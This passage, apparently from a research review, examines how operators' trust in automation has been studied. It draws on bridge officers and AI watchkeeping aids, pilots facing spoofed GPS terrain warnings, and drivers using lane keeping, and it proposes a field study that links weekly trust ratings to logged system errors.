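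Aalberg and a colleague also used a statistical method to group 1,009 written comments from bridge officers by theme. The themes included overtrust, predictability, easy manual takeover and performance in harsh weather. Officers evidently think about trust in terms of particular functions and conditions. But a frequent theme does not necessarily reflect a common failure, since people also write about accidents they have only heard of.

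Accident investigations connect a known failure with a particular crew. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground in 1995 after its satellite receiver lost its antenna signal and began estimating position from speed and heading, without the crew noticing. Aalberg quotes the official US investigators, who blamed the "watch officers' overreliance on the automated features of the integrated bridge system". The investigation is strong evidence of misuse, but overtrust is only an inference, because nobody had measured the officers' trust beforehand. Accident investigations also leave out crews who trusted similar equipment just as much and arrived safely.

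Inferring low trust is just as difficult. After a cargo ship grounded near Trondheim in May 2025, police concluded that its bridge watch alarm had not been active. Aalberg uses the case to illustrate the danger of turning off safety systems, but adds that the reason the alarm was inactive is unknown. The crew may have distrusted the alarm, found it annoying or forgotten it.

### AI watchkeeping aids in 2026

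Large fleets now use aids marketed as AI. *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* (The Maritime Executive, September 2026) describes how the shipping company Seaspan expanded its use of a watchkeeping aid from Orca AI to 100 ships. Torsten Pedersen, who was involved in the rollout and now manages ships for CMA CGM, says the company analysed how its captains manoeuvred when arriving and departing, gave them feedback and saw immediate safety improvements.

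The figure of 100 ships and the reported improvements come from people who sold or introduced the technology. Seaspan's data describe how well people steered the ships, and the improvement may have come mainly from the feedback to captains, which could help even if officers ignored the aid's alerts. The article gives no measurement of officers' trust and no error rate for the aid. A study of trust calibration would need data on how often the aid missed a vessel or raised a false alert.

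In the November 2026 opinion piece *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, Tsipursky asks how a ship operator can tell whether junior officers are learning to challenge an AI aid. He proposes an exercise in which the aid gives a reassuring summary and the instructor supplies a conflicting observation. The officer has to explain what the aid claims, what evidence would confirm or contradict it, and what remains unknown. This exercise could become a useful measurement with some changes. The aid would need to be right in about half of the exercises, because otherwise an officer who rejected every summary would get a perfect score.

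### Spoofed satellite signals

Spoofing could provide a natural test of whether trust recovers after a failure. A spoofer transmits false satellite-navigation signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. A terrain-warning system that compares this position with its map may then issue a pull-up warning when there is no high ground nearby. The F-16 system also relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to AFRL. The map and warning rules can work correctly throughout, and the warnings can become reliable again once the genuine signal returns.

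A single survey of pilots who had received false warnings could show that they were worried, but not whether their trust had recovered. To measure recovery, researchers would need trust ratings from the same pilots before the spoofing, soon afterwards and after several weeks of normal flights, along with a record of when each aircraft's position was false. Pilots should rate the receiver and the terrain warning separately, since they may reasonably blame one and not the other. Measuring how quickly they respond to warnings in a simulator would show whether any remaining distrust affects their behaviour.

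Pilots' trust in warnings should not always recover fully. Suppose that 19 of every 20 terrain warnings are false on routes through a region with frequent spoofing, while 19 of every 20 are true elsewhere. A well-calibrated pilot would believe warnings far less in that region and believe them again after leaving it. A pilot who kept distrusting them everywhere would be in danger when one was true. Even in the spoofed region, obeying every warning may be best, because an unnecessary climb is usually much less harmful than a crash. Researchers surveying pilots should therefore ask where they distrust warnings and what they would do if they received one there.

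### Linked and unlinked data

The table applies the three questions to the main field studies.

| Study | Trust | System's errors | Linked for the same operator and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 test pilots (Lyons and colleagues; Koltai and colleagues) | Interviews and a survey | Reliability known from tests | No |
| Survey of 142 F-16 pilots | Questionnaire | Only pilots' reports of activations | No |
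| F-16 pilots, first year (Ho and colleagues) | Interviews | Pilots' accounts of faults and saves | No |
| Tesla drivers, one month (IIHS) | Attention recorded instead | Attention warnings, not errors | No |
| Level 2 drivers, several weeks (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety) | Repeated surveys | Attention warnings, not errors | Trust compared with attention only |
| Tesla and BMW drivers, three months (Stapel and colleagues) | Use and attention recorded instead | No | No |
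| Norwegian ferry crews (Aalberg) | Interviews | Crews' accounts and observations on board | No |
| Seaspan's watchkeeping aid (The Maritime Executive) | No | Captains' manoeuvres analysed instead | No |

These studies show that operators often attribute their trust to good performance and that attention to driver assistance declines with use. Because none of them linked trust to logged system errors, they can't show whether operators who encountered more errors trusted the system less, or whether any drop in trust was large enough.

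### A direct test on a learned system

A direct test would need a time-stamped log of all the learned component's outputs and an independent record of what was there. For a lane-keeping system, reviewers could label errors from video. They should examine every takeover and a random sample of other periods, so that they also find errors the driver missed. The log would also have to include the software version and what the driver could see. After a trip, researchers could briefly ask drivers which errors they had noticed.

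About once a week, drivers would rate their trust in the lane keeping specifically. Researchers could then compare each driver's ratings after weeks with errors and after weeks without them.

Driver assistance is a good subject for a first field study because its errors are fairly frequent and visible. Suppose a system drifts out of its lane once every 500 kilometres and each driver covers 250 kilometres a week. Over 12 weeks, a driver would have about seven weeks without an error and five with at least one. Suppose also that an error lowers trust by an average of 5 points on a 100-point scale, that ordinary weekly variation has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that drivers differ somewhat in their reactions. A study of 20 to 25 drivers would then have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If a system failed only once in thousands of uses, a study would need hundreds of operators.

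The calculation assumes that trust recovers within a week. If one error lowers trust for a month, a simple comparison of weeks would underestimate its effect. Researchers would then need a model in which trust in one week depends on trust in the week before. They would also have to check that bad weather or heavy traffic had not caused both the errors and the lower ratings.

The AAA Foundation's study came closest to a complete field study of trust, since it followed the same drivers in real traffic and asked them repeatedly about trust. It mainly lacked a log of the cars' own errors. In aviation, Smith and Schnell measured trust during flight, but the autonomy was simulated. The Army exercise was designed to have soldiers use real drones with deliberately different success rates, but the drones broke down.
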